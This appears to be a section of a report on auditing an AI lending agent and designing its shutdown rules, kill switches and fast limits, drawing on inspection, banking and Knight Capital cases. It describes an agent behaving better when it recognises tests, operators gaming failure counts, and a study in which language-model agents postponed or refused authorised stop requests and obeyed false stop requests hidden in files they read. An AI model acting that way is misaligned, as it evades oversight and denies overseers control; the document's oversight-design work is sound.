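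None of this work shows a deployed decision agent behaving well for auditors and badly for customers, but such behaviour could make an audit much less likely to fail the agent. Suppose the lending agent recognises 80 percent of test applications and mistakes 20 percent of real ones for tests, which is roughly what a score of 0.88 could mean. Suppose also that it makes errors in 2 percent of the applications it takes for tests and 4 percent of the rest. Its error rate is then 3.6 percent on real applications and 2.4 percent on test applications. With the limit of 11 errors in 300, a sample from the log would fail the agent 52 percent of the time, while a batch of test applications would fail it only 11 percent of the time.

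The auditor can look for this difference as the West Virginia researchers did, by comparing test results with results in ordinary use. A large gap will show up quickly, but the one in this example is small. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the auditor would need about 3,200 test applications and 3,200 files from the log, or nearly a year of monthly audits. Using disguised copies of past applications as tests makes the comparison more precise, because the two groups of applicants are then nearly identical. The auditor also can't tell from a gap alone whether the model recognised the tests or an employee spotted them and changed the settings.

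### When to announce an audit

Advance notice gives the operator time to collect documents, make the right staff available and fix faults it already knows about. If it fixes those faults permanently, customers benefit too. Notice can also be fairer to a small lender, which might otherwise fail an audit because its only credit-model specialist was on holiday. The auditor is also less likely to waste a trip.

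*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial of the two approaches in Denmark. The researchers gave 23 public hospitals a date for a meeting with inspectors and let them assume that the inspection would take place in the two days before it. It did at 11 hospitals, but inspectors arrived at the other 12 about three months early. The unannounced visits found 0.6 percentage points more non-compliance across 113 indicators, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers had designed the trial around a difference of five points, and the results make even three points unlikely.

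However, the results would not be made public or affect a hospital's accreditation, so the hospitals with notice had little reason to prepare. An operator that could lose its lending agent has a much stronger reason. Ehlers and colleagues mention an Australian pilot study that suggested more organisations would fail to meet standards if inspections came at short notice. They also report complaints from Danish doctors that preparing for inspections took time away from patients, so giving notice isn't always less of a burden on the organisation under inspection.

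Hospitals seem to improve once inspectors arrive, as nursing homes do, even when the inspection is unannounced. A study of 1,984 US hospitals found that patients admitted during unannounced inspections were slightly less likely to die within 30 days than those admitted in the three weeks before or after. *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (Miller, 2017) reports that the effect didn't seem to come from the specific things inspectors check, and that the researchers attributed it to greater vigilance.

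For the lending agent, the auditor can announce interviews and document reviews. It can also announce an audit of past decisions, provided the operator has already sealed the log and can't predict which files the beacon will select. Only the live tests need a secret date. The auditor can run those tests without notice and, to be fair to a small lender, give the operator a week to explain any errors before recording a failure.

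## Setting how many failures trigger shutdown

One failed audit is weak evidence against a lending agent, because a sound agent with an error rate of 2 percent still fails the 300-file audit about 4 percent of the time. A faulty agent with an error rate of 4 percent fails it about 65 percent of the time. Before holding any audits, the oversight body can use these two failure rates to work out how long each agent would run under any failure limit.

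### How long a run of failures takes

Let *p* be the chance of failing one audit, and E(*k*) the average number of audits until *k* failures in a row. To fail *k* times in a row, an agent must first fail *k* − 1 times in a row and then face one more audit. It fails that audit with probability *p*, which completes the run. Otherwise the count goes back to zero, and the agent has another E(*k*) audits ahead of it on average. So

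E(*k*) = E(*k* − 1) + 1 + (1 − *p*) × E(*k*)

which gives E(*k*) = (E(*k* − 1) + 1) / *p*. Repeating this step from E(0) = 0 gives

E(*k*) = (1 − *p*ᵏ) / ((1 − *p*) × *p*ᵏ)

For the faulty agent, the first failure takes an average of 1/0.65, or about 1.5 audits. Two failures in a row take (1.54 + 1)/0.65, or about 3.9 audits, and three in a row take (3.9 + 1)/0.65, or about 7.5. The table assumes an audit every 30 days on average and 2,000 decisions a day.

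| *k* | Sound agent: audits until a false shutdown | In years | Faulty agent: audits until shutdown | In days | Decisions in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 2 | 1.5 | 46 | 92,000 |
| 2 | 650 | 53 | 3.9 | 117 | 234,000 |
| 3 | 16,300 | 1,340 | 7.5 | 226 | 450,000 |
| 4 | 407,000 | 33,000 | 13.1 | 394 | 789,000 |

Raising *k* by one makes a false shutdown about 25 times rarer and roughly doubles how long the faulty agent runs. With *k* at three, the faulty agent lasts 226 days because it passes about a third of its audits, and each pass resets its failure count to zero. In that time it makes about 9,000 more errors than the standard allows. There is a 15 percent chance that it will still be running after 12 audits.

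An agent that is only slightly worse than the standard can run for years before shutdown. With an error rate of 3 percent, it fails 29 percent of its audits and takes about 55 audits, or four and a half years, to fail three in a row.

### Why false shutdowns are likelier than the table suggests

The formula treats audits as independent. This is optimistic for a sound agent, because whatever caused one false failure may still be there at the next audit. A reviewer who has misunderstood the credit policy will misread it again next month. A run of unusual applicants, such as seasonal workers with irregular pay, can last a whole quarter. If the auditor draws each sample from the last 90 days of the log, some of the same decisions will count against the agent more than once.

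In an earlier example, an auditor wrongly marks one sound file in 100 as an error, which raises the false-failure rate to about 28 percent. If he keeps making that mistake, a sound agent will fail three audits in a row after about 60 audits, or five years, instead of 1,340 years.

Clustered false failures cause more wrongful shutdowns even if the overall false-failure rate stays at 4 percent. Suppose a sound agent has a 50 percent chance of failing an audit if it failed the previous one, because the cause persists, and a 2.1 percent chance if it passed. It still fails 4 percent of audits over the long run, but now takes 198 audits on average to fail three in a row. A regulator with 200 lenders would wrongly shut down about 12 a year, compared with one every six or seven years if failures were independent.

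Nobody will know what figure should replace 50 percent until an oversight body has audited sound agents for some time. In the meantime, the body should reduce the clustering by settling the operator's objections to one audit before it counts the next, drawing only on decisions made since the last audit, and giving the files behind the final failure to reviewers who didn't work on the earlier ones.

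### How an operator can keep resetting the count

The main weakness of a consecutive-failure rule is that a single pass resets the count to zero. If audits never made mistakes, an operator could run the agent carelessly until it failed, tighten its checks until it passed, and then loosen them again. The count would never go above one, so a rule with *k* set to two or more would never shut the agent down.

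The operator still takes a small risk of shutdown, because even a careful agent fails 4 percent of its audits. If *k* is three and the operator turns careful after the first failure, the rule would shut down its agent once in about 1,600 audits, or 132 years, and the agent would be careless for 60 percent of that time. If the operator turns careful only after a second failure, as in the earlier example, its agent would be careless 80 percent of the time and last about ten years.

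A lower *k* makes this riskier for the operator. With *k* at two, an operator who tightens after every failure can expect a shutdown in about five years. But the agent would still be careless 60 percent of the time until then, because lowering *k* brings the shutdown sooner without changing the agent's behavior before it.

### Rules with a longer memory

The oversight body can avoid most of this problem by not letting a single pass clear the record. The table compares several ways to do this, using the same 300-file audit.

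| Shutdown rule | Sound agent: average audits until shutdown | Faulty agent: average audits until shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Two failures in a row | 650 | 3.9 |
| Three failures in a row | 16,300 | 7.5 |
| Two failures in any three audits | 344 | 3.3 |
| Three failures in total, however far apart | 75 | 4.6 |
| Points: add 3 for a failure, subtract 1 for a pass, shut down at 7 | 2,800 | 4.8 |
| Errors: add the errors found, subtract 9 per audit, shut down at 6 | 440 | 2.6 |

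If two failures in any three audits trigger shutdown, the sequence fail, pass, fail shuts the agent down. An operator that cheats has to stay careful for two audits after each failure, which cuts its careless time to 44 percent. It can expect a shutdown in under four years.

Counting failures over an agent's whole lifetime prevents operators from resetting the count, but it eventually shuts down every agent. Even a sound agent accumulates three false failures in about six years. If the count restarts each January, only about one sound agent in 90 would have three false failures among a year's 12 audits. However, an operator that reaches December with no failures can then be careless with little risk of shutdown.

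The last two rows are versions of the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for monitoring factory output. Both scores rise with bad results and fall with good ones, but never drop below zero, so good results from earlier years can't build up to offset later failures. The weights in the points version depend on how strongly each result indicates whether an agent is faulty or sound. A faulty agent is about 16 times as likely as a sound one to fail an audit, while a sound agent is 2.7 times as likely as a faulty one to pass. Taking logarithms of these ratios allows evidence from several audits to be added together, and on that scale a failure counts for nearly three times as much as a pass.

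The points rule takes about two-thirds as long to shut down the faulty agent as a rule of three failures in a row, and a sound agent would still run for an average of 230 years. The points rule is also harder to game. An audit adds 1.6 points on average when the operator is careless and removes 0.84 when it is careful, so an operator that wants to stay below seven points can't be careless for much more than a third of its audits in the long run.

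The version that counts errors uses information that a pass-or-fail result leaves out. An agent that makes 10 errors in each of three audits passes all three, so its failure count stays at zero. But a sound agent would make 30 errors in 900 files only about once in 200 attempts. Under the errors rule, the score of the agent making 10 errors per audit would rise by one each time. The errors rule causes fewer false shutdowns than a rule of two failures in any three audits, and it stops the faulty agent sooner. However, a single audit with 15 errors is enough to shut an agent down, and the rule is much harder to explain to an operator or a judge than a consecutive-failure rule.

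Abraham Wald, an Austro-Hungarian-born statistician who worked for the US military during the Second World War, developed a related test for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. For the lending agent, the auditor would open files one at a time and keep a score:

- add ln(0.04/0.02), or 0.693, for each error;
- subtract ln(0.98/0.96), or 0.0206, for each sound file.

One error therefore cancels out about 34 sound files. If the auditor accepts a 5 percent risk of calling a sound agent faulty and a 10 percent risk of calling a faulty agent sound, the audit stops when the score reaches 2.89 or falls to −2.25. The auditor declares the agent faulty at the upper limit and sound at the lower one. This takes roughly 300 to 350 files on average, compared with about 600 for a fixed sample with the same risks.

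Wald's test assesses one period and assumes that the error rate is constant during it. If the auditor ran a single test for years, the errors from a new fault would have to outweigh all the earlier good results before the test detected it. The test is therefore better suited to follow-up investigations, when an auditor has just failed an agent and wants to know whether the failure was bad luck. ISO (2005), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, uses this kind of sequential sampling for factory goods.

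### Auditing more often after a failure

An oversight body can also respond to a failure by holding the next audit sooner. With *k* still at three, for example, it could keep the average gap at 30 days while the count is zero and shorten it to seven days while the count is one or two. It would raise the chance of an audit in each morning's draw from 1 in 30 to 1 in 7, so the dates would remain unpredictable.

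The faulty agent still faces 7.5 audits on average. Of these, 3.6 come when the count is zero and 3.9 when it is higher, so the average time to shutdown is

3.64 × 30 + 3.91 × 7 = 137 days

instead of 226. The agent makes about 273,000 decisions in that time instead of 450,000. A sound agent is rarely on the weekly schedule, so it needs only about 3 percent more audits, and its chance of failing three in a row hardly changes. The auditor does need spare staff, because reading 300 files in a week takes four people.

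However, the faster schedule also helps an operator that cheats. After a failure, the operator needs to be careful only until its next pass clears the count, which now takes about a week instead of a month. If it tightens its checks after every failure, it can be careless 86 percent of the time, up from 60 percent. Faster audits should therefore come with a rule that makes the failure count harder to clear.

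### How factories tighten and stop inspection

Buyers of factory goods faced the same problem long ago and combined these ideas in one scheme. In the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), a buyer inspects a sample from each batch and moves a supplier between levels of inspection:

1. Inspection starts at the normal level. If the buyer rejects two batches out of any five or fewer in a row, it moves to tightened inspection, which uses a stricter test.
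2. The supplier returns to normal inspection after five accepted batches in a row.
3. If the total number of rejected batches during a spell of tightened inspection reaches five, the buyer stops accepting batches under the scheme.
4. Sampling can resume only after the supplier has taken corrective action, and it resumes at the tightened level.

A supplier with ten accepted batches in a row and few enough defects can also move to reduced inspection, which uses smaller samples, if production is steady. One rejected batch ends reduced inspection.

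The department has since cancelled the standard, but ISO 2859-1, the international equivalent, works the same way. SQC Online's chart, *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, shows the same triggers of two in five, five in a row and a total of five. The current edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), adds rules that let a buyer skip some batches from very good suppliers. Its list of main changes doesn't include any to the rules for tightening or stopping. *Information Document on Practical Examples of Sampling Plans*, from the UN's food agency (FAO), applies the tightening rules to visible defects in fruit and vegetables.

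The scheme isn't limited to physical goods. The previous edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999), lists data, records and administrative procedures among its uses. It also states that the purpose is to put "economic and psychological pressure" on suppliers. A month of loan decisions is a reasonable equivalent of a batch, except that it can't be sent back if it is rejected, because the lender's customers have already received their decisions.

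If the oversight body copied the scheme with monthly audits and kept the same 11-error limit at both levels, the faulty agent would reach tightened inspection after 3.1 audits on average and collect five failures after another 7.7. The total of almost 11 months is longer than the rule of three failures in a row would take. The scheme can be this slow because the buyer is protected in the meantime by rejecting bad batches.

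Its rule for passes is more useful to the lender. During tightened inspection, one accepted batch doesn't erase an earlier rejection. A supplier that cuts corners until it is put on tightened inspection, then stops until five batches in a row are accepted, cuts corners on only about a third of its batches.

A later US military standard, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916*, closes more of the gap. Before inspection can return to normal, the supplier must have five batches accepted and must also have corrected the cause of the defects. Under this rule, the lender could no longer count tightening a setting for a few weeks as a repair. The operator would have to show what went wrong, and the auditor could check the settings history to see whether the change lasted.

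### How bank regulators count a model's failures

Banks use statistical models to estimate how much they could lose from trading, and those estimates help set how much capital they must hold. The main measure is value-at-risk. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk at the 99 percent level is $10 million, its loss should exceed $10 million on only one trading day in 100. A day with a larger loss is called an exception.

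The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international rules for banks, counts exceptions over the last 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce about 2.5. The rules sort the results into three zones, each with a multiplier used to calculate the capital requirement. The last two columns of the table show how often a model would fall in each zone by chance if exceptions were independent from day to day.

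| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Accurate model (1% of days) | Poor model (3% of days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 22.1% |

The amber zone is for uncertain cases, since both good and bad models end up there. Each further exception makes the model more expensive to use, so the bank has a reason to fix it long before it reaches the red zone. In the red zone, the supervisor automatically raises the multiplier and may also ban the model. A lender's oversight body could similarly lower the agent's daily lending limit after each failed audit.

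For individual trading desks, the rule works more like an automatic shutdown. A desk loses the use of its internal model if, in 12 months, it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99 percent level or more than 30 at the 97.5 percent level. It can keep trading, but the bank must calculate the desk's capital requirement with a standard formula.

The desk limit is lenient. A desk with an accurate model would exceed 12 exceptions in about two years in a million. But if losses exceeded the model's estimate on 4 percent of days, four times as often as they should, the desk would cross the limit in only about one year in five. Real exceptions cluster, because volatile markets can produce several in a week, so a desk with an accurate model is more likely to cross the limit than this calculation suggests.

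Under these rules, an exception stays in the count for 250 trading days, regardless of how the bank performs afterward. A day also counts as an exception if the bank can't produce the profit figure or the risk estimate, which removes the incentive to lose unfavorable data. The bank must document and explain every exception, even when it remains in the green zone.

The rules also make it harder for a desk to regain the use of its model than to keep it. A second test compares the profits and losses that a desk's risk model predicts with those from revaluing its actual positions. A desk fails this test if the correlation between the two drops below 0.70, but to return it needs a correlation above 0.80, a good result on a second statistic, and an acceptable number of exceptions over the past 12 months. The Basel Committee says banks must update each desk's status every quarter, so without that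 gap, a desk with a correlation near 0.70 could lose and regain its model each quarter. The lender could likewise shut an agent down at an estimated error rate of 4 percent and restart it only when tests show 2 percent or less.

### Circuit breakers in software

A software circuit breaker is an automatic stop that protects one program from the failure of another. If a lender's website keeps calling a credit bureau's server that has stopped responding, the calls pile up and the website can fail too. The breaker counts failed calls and, after too many, blocks further calls for a while. As in electrical wiring, a "closed" breaker lets calls through and an "open" one blocks them.

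The simplest kind of rule counts consecutive failures. *Request handler circuit breaker advice*, the documentation for one circuit breaker tool, describes a breaker that opens after five consecutive failures by default and resets the count to zero after any success. Martin Fowler's article *Circuit Breaker* also sets the limit at five failures in its example code.

Other designs have moved away from counting consecutive failures. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* describes a breaker that opens when a set number of failures occur within a set interval, so occasional failures don't trigger it. After a pause, the breaker becomes "half-open" and lets a few calls through as a trial. It closes after a set number of consecutive successes, but any failure reopens it. Polly's *Migration guide from v7 to v8* says that version 8 of the software library no longer supports breakers that count consecutive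 failures and instead offers one that measures the share of calls that fail.

A failure rate needs plenty of data. Polly doesn't apply the rate until there have been a minimum number of calls, so below that number the breaker stays closed even if every call fails. The default minimum in the settings Microsoft (2025) describes is 100 calls in 30 seconds. A lender with one audit a month would need more than eight years to collect 100 audit results. This is a good reason for the auditor to use the error rate across files, which it reads 300 at a time, rather than the share of audits the agent fails.

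A mistaken shutdown also does much less harm in software. Microsoft's default keeps the breaker open for only five seconds, so programmers can use sensitive settings, but shutting down a lending agent may take weeks to reverse. The software pattern is therefore a better model for the lender's fast limits, such as the $20 million cap on daily approvals, than for its response to failed audits.

### Choosing the failure count and the interval together

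How well a given *k* protects borrowers depends on the interval between audits. Shutting a system down after three consecutive failures at ten-day intervals can protect them better than shutting it down after a single failure at six-month intervals. The oversight body should therefore first decide how much harm it can accept before a shutdown, and then choose *k* and the audit interval together to stay within that limit.

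Suppose the oversight body will accept 3,000 wrong decisions beyond the tolerated 2 percent before a faulty agent stops. With an error rate of 4 percent, the agent makes 40 extra errors a day, so it has 75 days on average. The interval follows from

average gap = tolerable harm / (extra harm per day × E(*k*))

For two failures in a row, this gives 3,000 / (40 × 3.9), or about 19 days. The table shows the result for several rules, each of which stops the faulty agent after 75 days on average. The last rule combines the weekly audits described above with the factories' way of clearing the record. After one failure, the auditor switches to weekly audits until the agent either passes five in a row, which clears its record, or reaches three failures in total, which shuts it down.

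| Rule | Normal gap | Audits a year for a sound agent | Average time until a false shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure | 49 days | 7 | 3 years |
| Two in a row | 19 days | 19 | 34 years |
| Three in a row | 10 days | 37 | 440 years |
| Two in a row, weekly audits after a failure | 27 days | 14 | 47 years |
| Three failures before five passes in a row, weekly audits after a failure | 34 days | 12 | 72 years |

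Requiring three failures in a row protects a sound agent by far the most, but it takes 37 audits a year, or about 5,500 hours of reading. The last rule needs only a third as many audits, and a sound agent would still run for 72 years on average before being shut down. If false failures cluster, all the times in the last column will be shorter, so a firm might reasonably want those times to include a margin of several decades.

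The oversight body should then repeat the calculation for other error rates, because 4 percent isn't the worst case. Under the last rule, an agent with a 3 percent error rate makes only 20 extra errors a day, but it runs for 227 days before shutdown and makes about 4,500 extra errors in total. An agent with a 6 percent error rate fails nearly every audit and runs for only about 50 days, but it still makes about 4,000 extra errors, mostly while waiting for its first audit. Cutting the normal gap between audits to 19 days keeps the average number of extra errors below 3,000 at all three error rates. A sound agent is then audited about 22 times a year, and the average time until a false shutdown falls to 41 years.

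An average of 41 years between wrongful shutdowns may be plenty for one lender, but a regulator overseeing 200 lenders would have about five wrongful shutdowns a year. The regulator could require a fourth failure and audit more often to offset the delay, or have a second team confirm the third failure before the agent stops.

An operator can still cheat under this rule by being careless until its first failure, careful until it has five passes in a row, and then careless again. With a 19-day gap between audits, it would be careless for about 43 percent of the time and avoid shutdown for more than five years. At $1,000 for each careless day, it would gain roughly $860,000 before shutdown. Adjusting *k* changes how long this lasts, but by the deterrence condition in the section on intervals, a penalty of about $31,000 for every failed audit would make it unprofitable from the start.

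## Making the shutdown work

A person or an automated system has to stop the lending agent after its last permitted failure. The operator and the oversight body should agree in advance on what will be shut down, who can shut it down, and what happens to unfinished work.

### What to switch off

The table lists four kinds of stop, from narrowest to widest. The trading agent in it places orders on a stock exchange by itself.

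| What stops | Lending agent | Trading agent | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| New decisions | It takes no more applications | It sends no more orders | Approved loans and earlier orders still go through |
| Unfinished business | Staff hold unpaid loans and unsent letters | The firm cancels orders that haven't executed | Applicants wait, and the firm keeps the shares it already holds |
| Access to accounts | The bank rejects the agent's payments | The firm's gateway rejects the agent's orders | The agent may keep making decisions that have no effect |
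| The whole system | Website, agent and records go offline | Trading, monitoring and records go offline | Staff can't see what they need to fix |

After the final failed audit, the lender should stop new decisions, cut off the agent's access to payments and letters, and keep the records available. If the lender stops only new decisions, bad approvals already made can still be paid, and a fault that began in the morning could have produced several hundred of them by noon. Switching off everything is usually excessive, because staff need the records to contact applicants and the auditor needs the log.

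To stop one agent without stopping the others, a firm has to know which agent took each action. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires trading firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, and to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. The lender similarly needs to label every payout with the agent responsible for it.

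### Who can stop it, and how quickly

A person, an automatic limit or the failure count can trigger a shutdown, but these triggers don't all need to act equally fast. An agent with a 4 percent error rate runs for more than seven months on average before it fails three audits in a row. Waiting until that evening to shut it down in an orderly way adds at most 40 errors. A limit on payouts, however, has to act before the next payment goes out.

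To act quickly, people need clear authority. Under the European Commission's rules, a trading firm's monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds, but the alert is little use if the employee who sees it has to find a manager first. *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by the UK's markets regulator, the FCA, looked at ten trading firms and found that some had not clearly defined who was responsible for the controls on their orders. The lender should let any employee on duty stop the agent without asking permission.

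Restarting the agent should be harder than stopping it. The UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, expects firms that use trading algorithms to have both manual and automatic stops, and to require a person to restart trading after either (PRA, 2018).

The failure count stops the agent only if someone acts on it, and an operator that has to shut down its own agent may find reasons to delay. An expiring permit could remove the operator from that step. The lender's bank would pay out the agent's loans only while the agent held a valid permit, which the oversight body would renew daily until the final failure. Blocking payments doesn't prevent wrongful refusals, so the service that sends the lender's letters would have to check the permit too.

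The drawback is that a computer fault at the oversight body could stop a sound agent. A permit lasting three days would outlast most such faults, but a failed agent could then make up to 6,000 more decisions before its permit expired.

### Leaving a safe state

For a trading agent, the first step towards a safe state is to cancel its unexecuted orders. The firm must then decide whether to hold or close its positions, meaning the shares and other assets it has bought or sold. Selling everything at once can push the price down while the firm is still selling. Holding exposes the firm to losses if the market moves against it.

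Cancelling orders can increase the risk. Suppose the agent has bought $10 million of shares and is selling $10 million of matching futures to offset any loss if the shares fall. If the switch cancels the remaining orders after the agent has sold only $4 million of futures, $6 million of the shares are unprotected, and a 2 percent fall costs the firm $120,000. A person should be ready to sell the remaining futures by hand. The European Commission requires firms to have other arrangements for managing open orders and positions, and to be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market.

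The lending agent's safe state depends on how far each application has got:

- New applicants join a queue for staff or for a simpler model.
- Staff start half-processed applications again, using the documents they already have.
- Staff check approved but unpaid loans the same day and pay the sound ones.
- Staff hold refusal letters until someone has reread the files.
- Borrowers keep the loans they have already received, even if the agent approved them by mistake.

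Most lenders don't have enough staff to handle the queue. At five minutes per application, five spare loan officers can handle 480 a day, so the queue grows by 1,520 a day. A simple scorecard that settles three in four applications would leave 500 a day for staff, or roughly 42 hours of work, which five officers could just about manage. The lender should test the scorecard before a shutdown and give it a separate data feed in case bad data caused the shutdown.

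### When stopping does harm

A trading firm that stops trading may fail to meet contractual or other obligations, including those to its customers, so the PRA tells firms to plan for a malfunction that stops trading. The FCA describes algorithmic trading firms as a major source of liquidity, meaning that other investors rely on them to buy and sell, so their sudden withdrawal can also make trading harder for everyone.

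In the lender's case, a shutdown does harm mostly by delaying applicants. Suppose a wrong decision costs an applicant or the lender $500 on average, so a 4 percent error rate does $20,000 of extra damage a day. A full stop that delays 1,520 applicants a day does more daily harm than the fault if each delay costs more than about $13. Someone who needs a loan to repair the car they drive to work could easily lose more than that. A stop may still be right, because it lasts days or weeks while an unrepaired fault can last much longer, but the lender should take the harm from delays into account.

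A partial stop often works better when the auditor knows where the errors are. In an earlier example, one refusal in 20 was wrong and the agent made no other mistakes. The lender could let the agent keep approving loans but have staff review the 600 refusals a day. That would take 50 staff hours a day instead of the 167 needed for a full stop, and it would give the 30 people wrongly refused each day another chance. If the errors were all in one type of loan, the lender could stop the agent from deciding just those loans.

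An operator will nearly always prefer a partial stop, whatever the evidence. The shutdown rule should therefore list beforehand which failures qualify for a partial stop. If nobody knows the cause of a failure, the agent should stop completely.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, one of its programs sent millions of unwanted orders over about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

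The program was a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had once stopped this code when it had filled a customer's order. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never checked whether the old code still worked without it.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new software that reused the old code's on-switch for a different purpose. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on August 1, customer orders switched on the old code on that server, and without the counter it kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. From 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and had sold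 about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in others.

Averaged over the 45 minutes, Knight's positions grew by about $2.5 million a second and its eventual loss by about $10 million a minute. The table uses these averages, although the actual rates probably varied.

| Time | What happened | Control that could have stopped it | Approximate loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| From July 27 | A technician missed a server | A second technician checking the installation | None |
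| 8:01 a.m. | Knight's system sent the first of 97 e-mails about the error | An alarm based on those e-mails, 89 minutes before the opening | None |
| First seconds of faulty trading | The router sent orders for more shares than customers wanted | An automatic comparison of orders going in and coming out | Well under $1 million |
| About one second in | An internal account passed its $2 million limit | An automatic block on orders above the limit | Well under $1 million |
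| First five minutes | Senior staff could see a large position building up | A written instruction to disconnect the router | Up to $50 million |
| About 45 minutes in | Knight stopped the orders | | $460 million |

Knight had several parts of a working shutdown system, but they weren't connected. The e-mails identified the problem, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. No software enforced the $2 million limit. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. One of Knight's other trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies.

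Staff then made the problem worse by trying to fix it while the router was running. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on the old code there as well. Although only one server in eight was faulty at first, a partial stop would have been unreliable because the account also held positions from other sources, and staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. They should have disconnected the whole router and investigated afterwards.

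### Why audits need fast limits as well

Periodic audits can't catch a failure like Knight's while it is happening. With a 1-in-30 draw each morning, an audit would probably not have taken place on August 1. Even if it had, reading the files would have taken far longer than 45 minutes. A sample of the previous month's orders wouldn't have revealed the fault either, because the old code hadn't yet sent any of them.

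However, a good audit could have found the missing controls. According to the SEC, Knight's controls had been inadequate since at least July 2011, but the firm's periodic reviews did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The lending agent's auditor should therefore test the fast limits as well as the agent's decisions, for example by submitting a test payment above the limit to see whether the bank blocks it.

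What a shutdown rule measures matters as much as its speed. Suppose the agent approves 70 percent of its 2,000 daily applications, for an average of $10,000 each, and a software fault makes it pay every loan twice. The bank pays out $28 million that day, but approvals total only $14 million, so its $20 million limit on approvals never triggers. A $20 million limit on payouts would stop the agent after about 1,430 applications, when it had already paid out $10 million in duplicates. Requiring each payout to match an unpaid approval would block the first duplicate.

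### Whether AI agents obey a stop order

Knight's router followed its instructions, even if they were the wrong ones. An operator can also ask an agent built on a language model to stop. *ShutdownMod* (October 2026) is a large test of how models respond to that request.

The researchers took 50 software tasks each from the test sets SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 recorded sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' work with coding agents. They inserted each of six stop requests separately at ten points in the recording of each task or session and gave each version to seven models, for a planned total of 63,000 tests. The requests included a plain order to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer and a warning that the agent had nearly used up its computing budget. Each request had a digital signature, and the model could ask for a check that it came from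 the authorised operator. The model could then stop, ask to postpone the shutdown or refuse.

The table shows how often each model gave a valid reply agreeing to stop, followed by its highest rate of non-compliance in any of the three collections. Non-compliance means the model postponed stopping, refused to stop or tried to carry on with the task.

| Model | Stopped: SWE-bench Verified | Stopped: Terminal-Bench 2 | Stopped: SWE-chat | Highest non-compliance |
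|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 99.7% | 98.0% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100.0% | 99.4% | 98.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2% | 98.8% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Fable 5 | 97.1% | 93.9% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 96.3% | 94.1% | 93.1% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.6% | 71.5% | 97.4% | 8.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 97.4% | 73.9% | 89.9% | 11.7% |
| All seven | 96.8% | 90.3% | 96.7% | |

The two measures don't add up to 100 percent because some replies, such as empty or wrongly formatted ones, counted as neither a valid stop nor non-compliance. Fable 5 almost never refused, but it failed to give a valid stop in about 6 percent of the Terminal-Bench tests. An operator waiting for the agent to stop would care about both kinds of failure.

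The models' stated reasons varied with the setting. On Terminal-Bench, the models called the request suspicious in 39 percent of their non-compliant replies and put the task first in 22 percent. On SWE-bench, they gave no reason in 52 percent and said the work was nearly finished in 14 percent. Kimi K3 read one budget warning as a reason to hurry and apply its fix. These are the models' own explanations, sorted by another AI model, so they don't prove why the models carried on.

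Confirming that a shutdown request was genuine didn't always help. On SWE-chat, 61 percent of the non-compliant replies came after the model had received confirmation. Some of the non-compliant replies may reflect confusion rather than resistance, because 18.5 percent of them accepted the shutdown but chose the command for postponing it.

Without signatures, non-compliance on Terminal-Bench rose from 11.7 to 47.5 percent for Qwen and from zero to 23 percent for Fable 5. Some models also obeyed false stop requests that the researchers had hidden in files the models read during their work. Gemini stopped for 26 of the 32 false requests, Grok for 15, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. A sentence in an applicant's payslip could therefore stop a lending agent that obeys stop requests from anyone.

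The results may not carry over to lending, because all the tasks involved software. The lender could check this by running the same test on recordings of its own agent. The researchers also blocked the models' commands during the tests, so a reply agreeing to stop doesn't show that a running agent would have shut down and stayed off. They didn't test whether an agent would try to prevent a stop request from being sent.

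### A switch that doesn't need the agent's cooperation

A kill switch needs more than a high rate of obedience. Suppose the lender runs 20 copies of its agent at once, and each stops when asked 96.8 percent of the time, the average on SWE-bench. If the copies respond independently, all 20 will stop only about 52 percent of the time. At the Terminal-Bench average of 90.3 percent, that falls to 13 percent. The lender could ask again, but it would first have to find out which copies were still running.

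An outside switch is useful even if an agent wouldn't resist shutdown, because a fault that makes the agent behave badly can also damage the part that is supposed to stop it. Knight's old code had no goals, but it kept trading because its only instruction to stop depended on a counter that Knight had moved.

The switch should therefore sit somewhere the agent's decisions must pass through before they take effect. Many of the trading firms the FCA reviewed check orders on an internal server, and an order that breaks a limit can't leave the firm's gateway. The lender's equivalents are the bank that pays out the loans and the service that sends the letters. The agent should have no password that lets it change the limits, renew its own permit or use another payment route.

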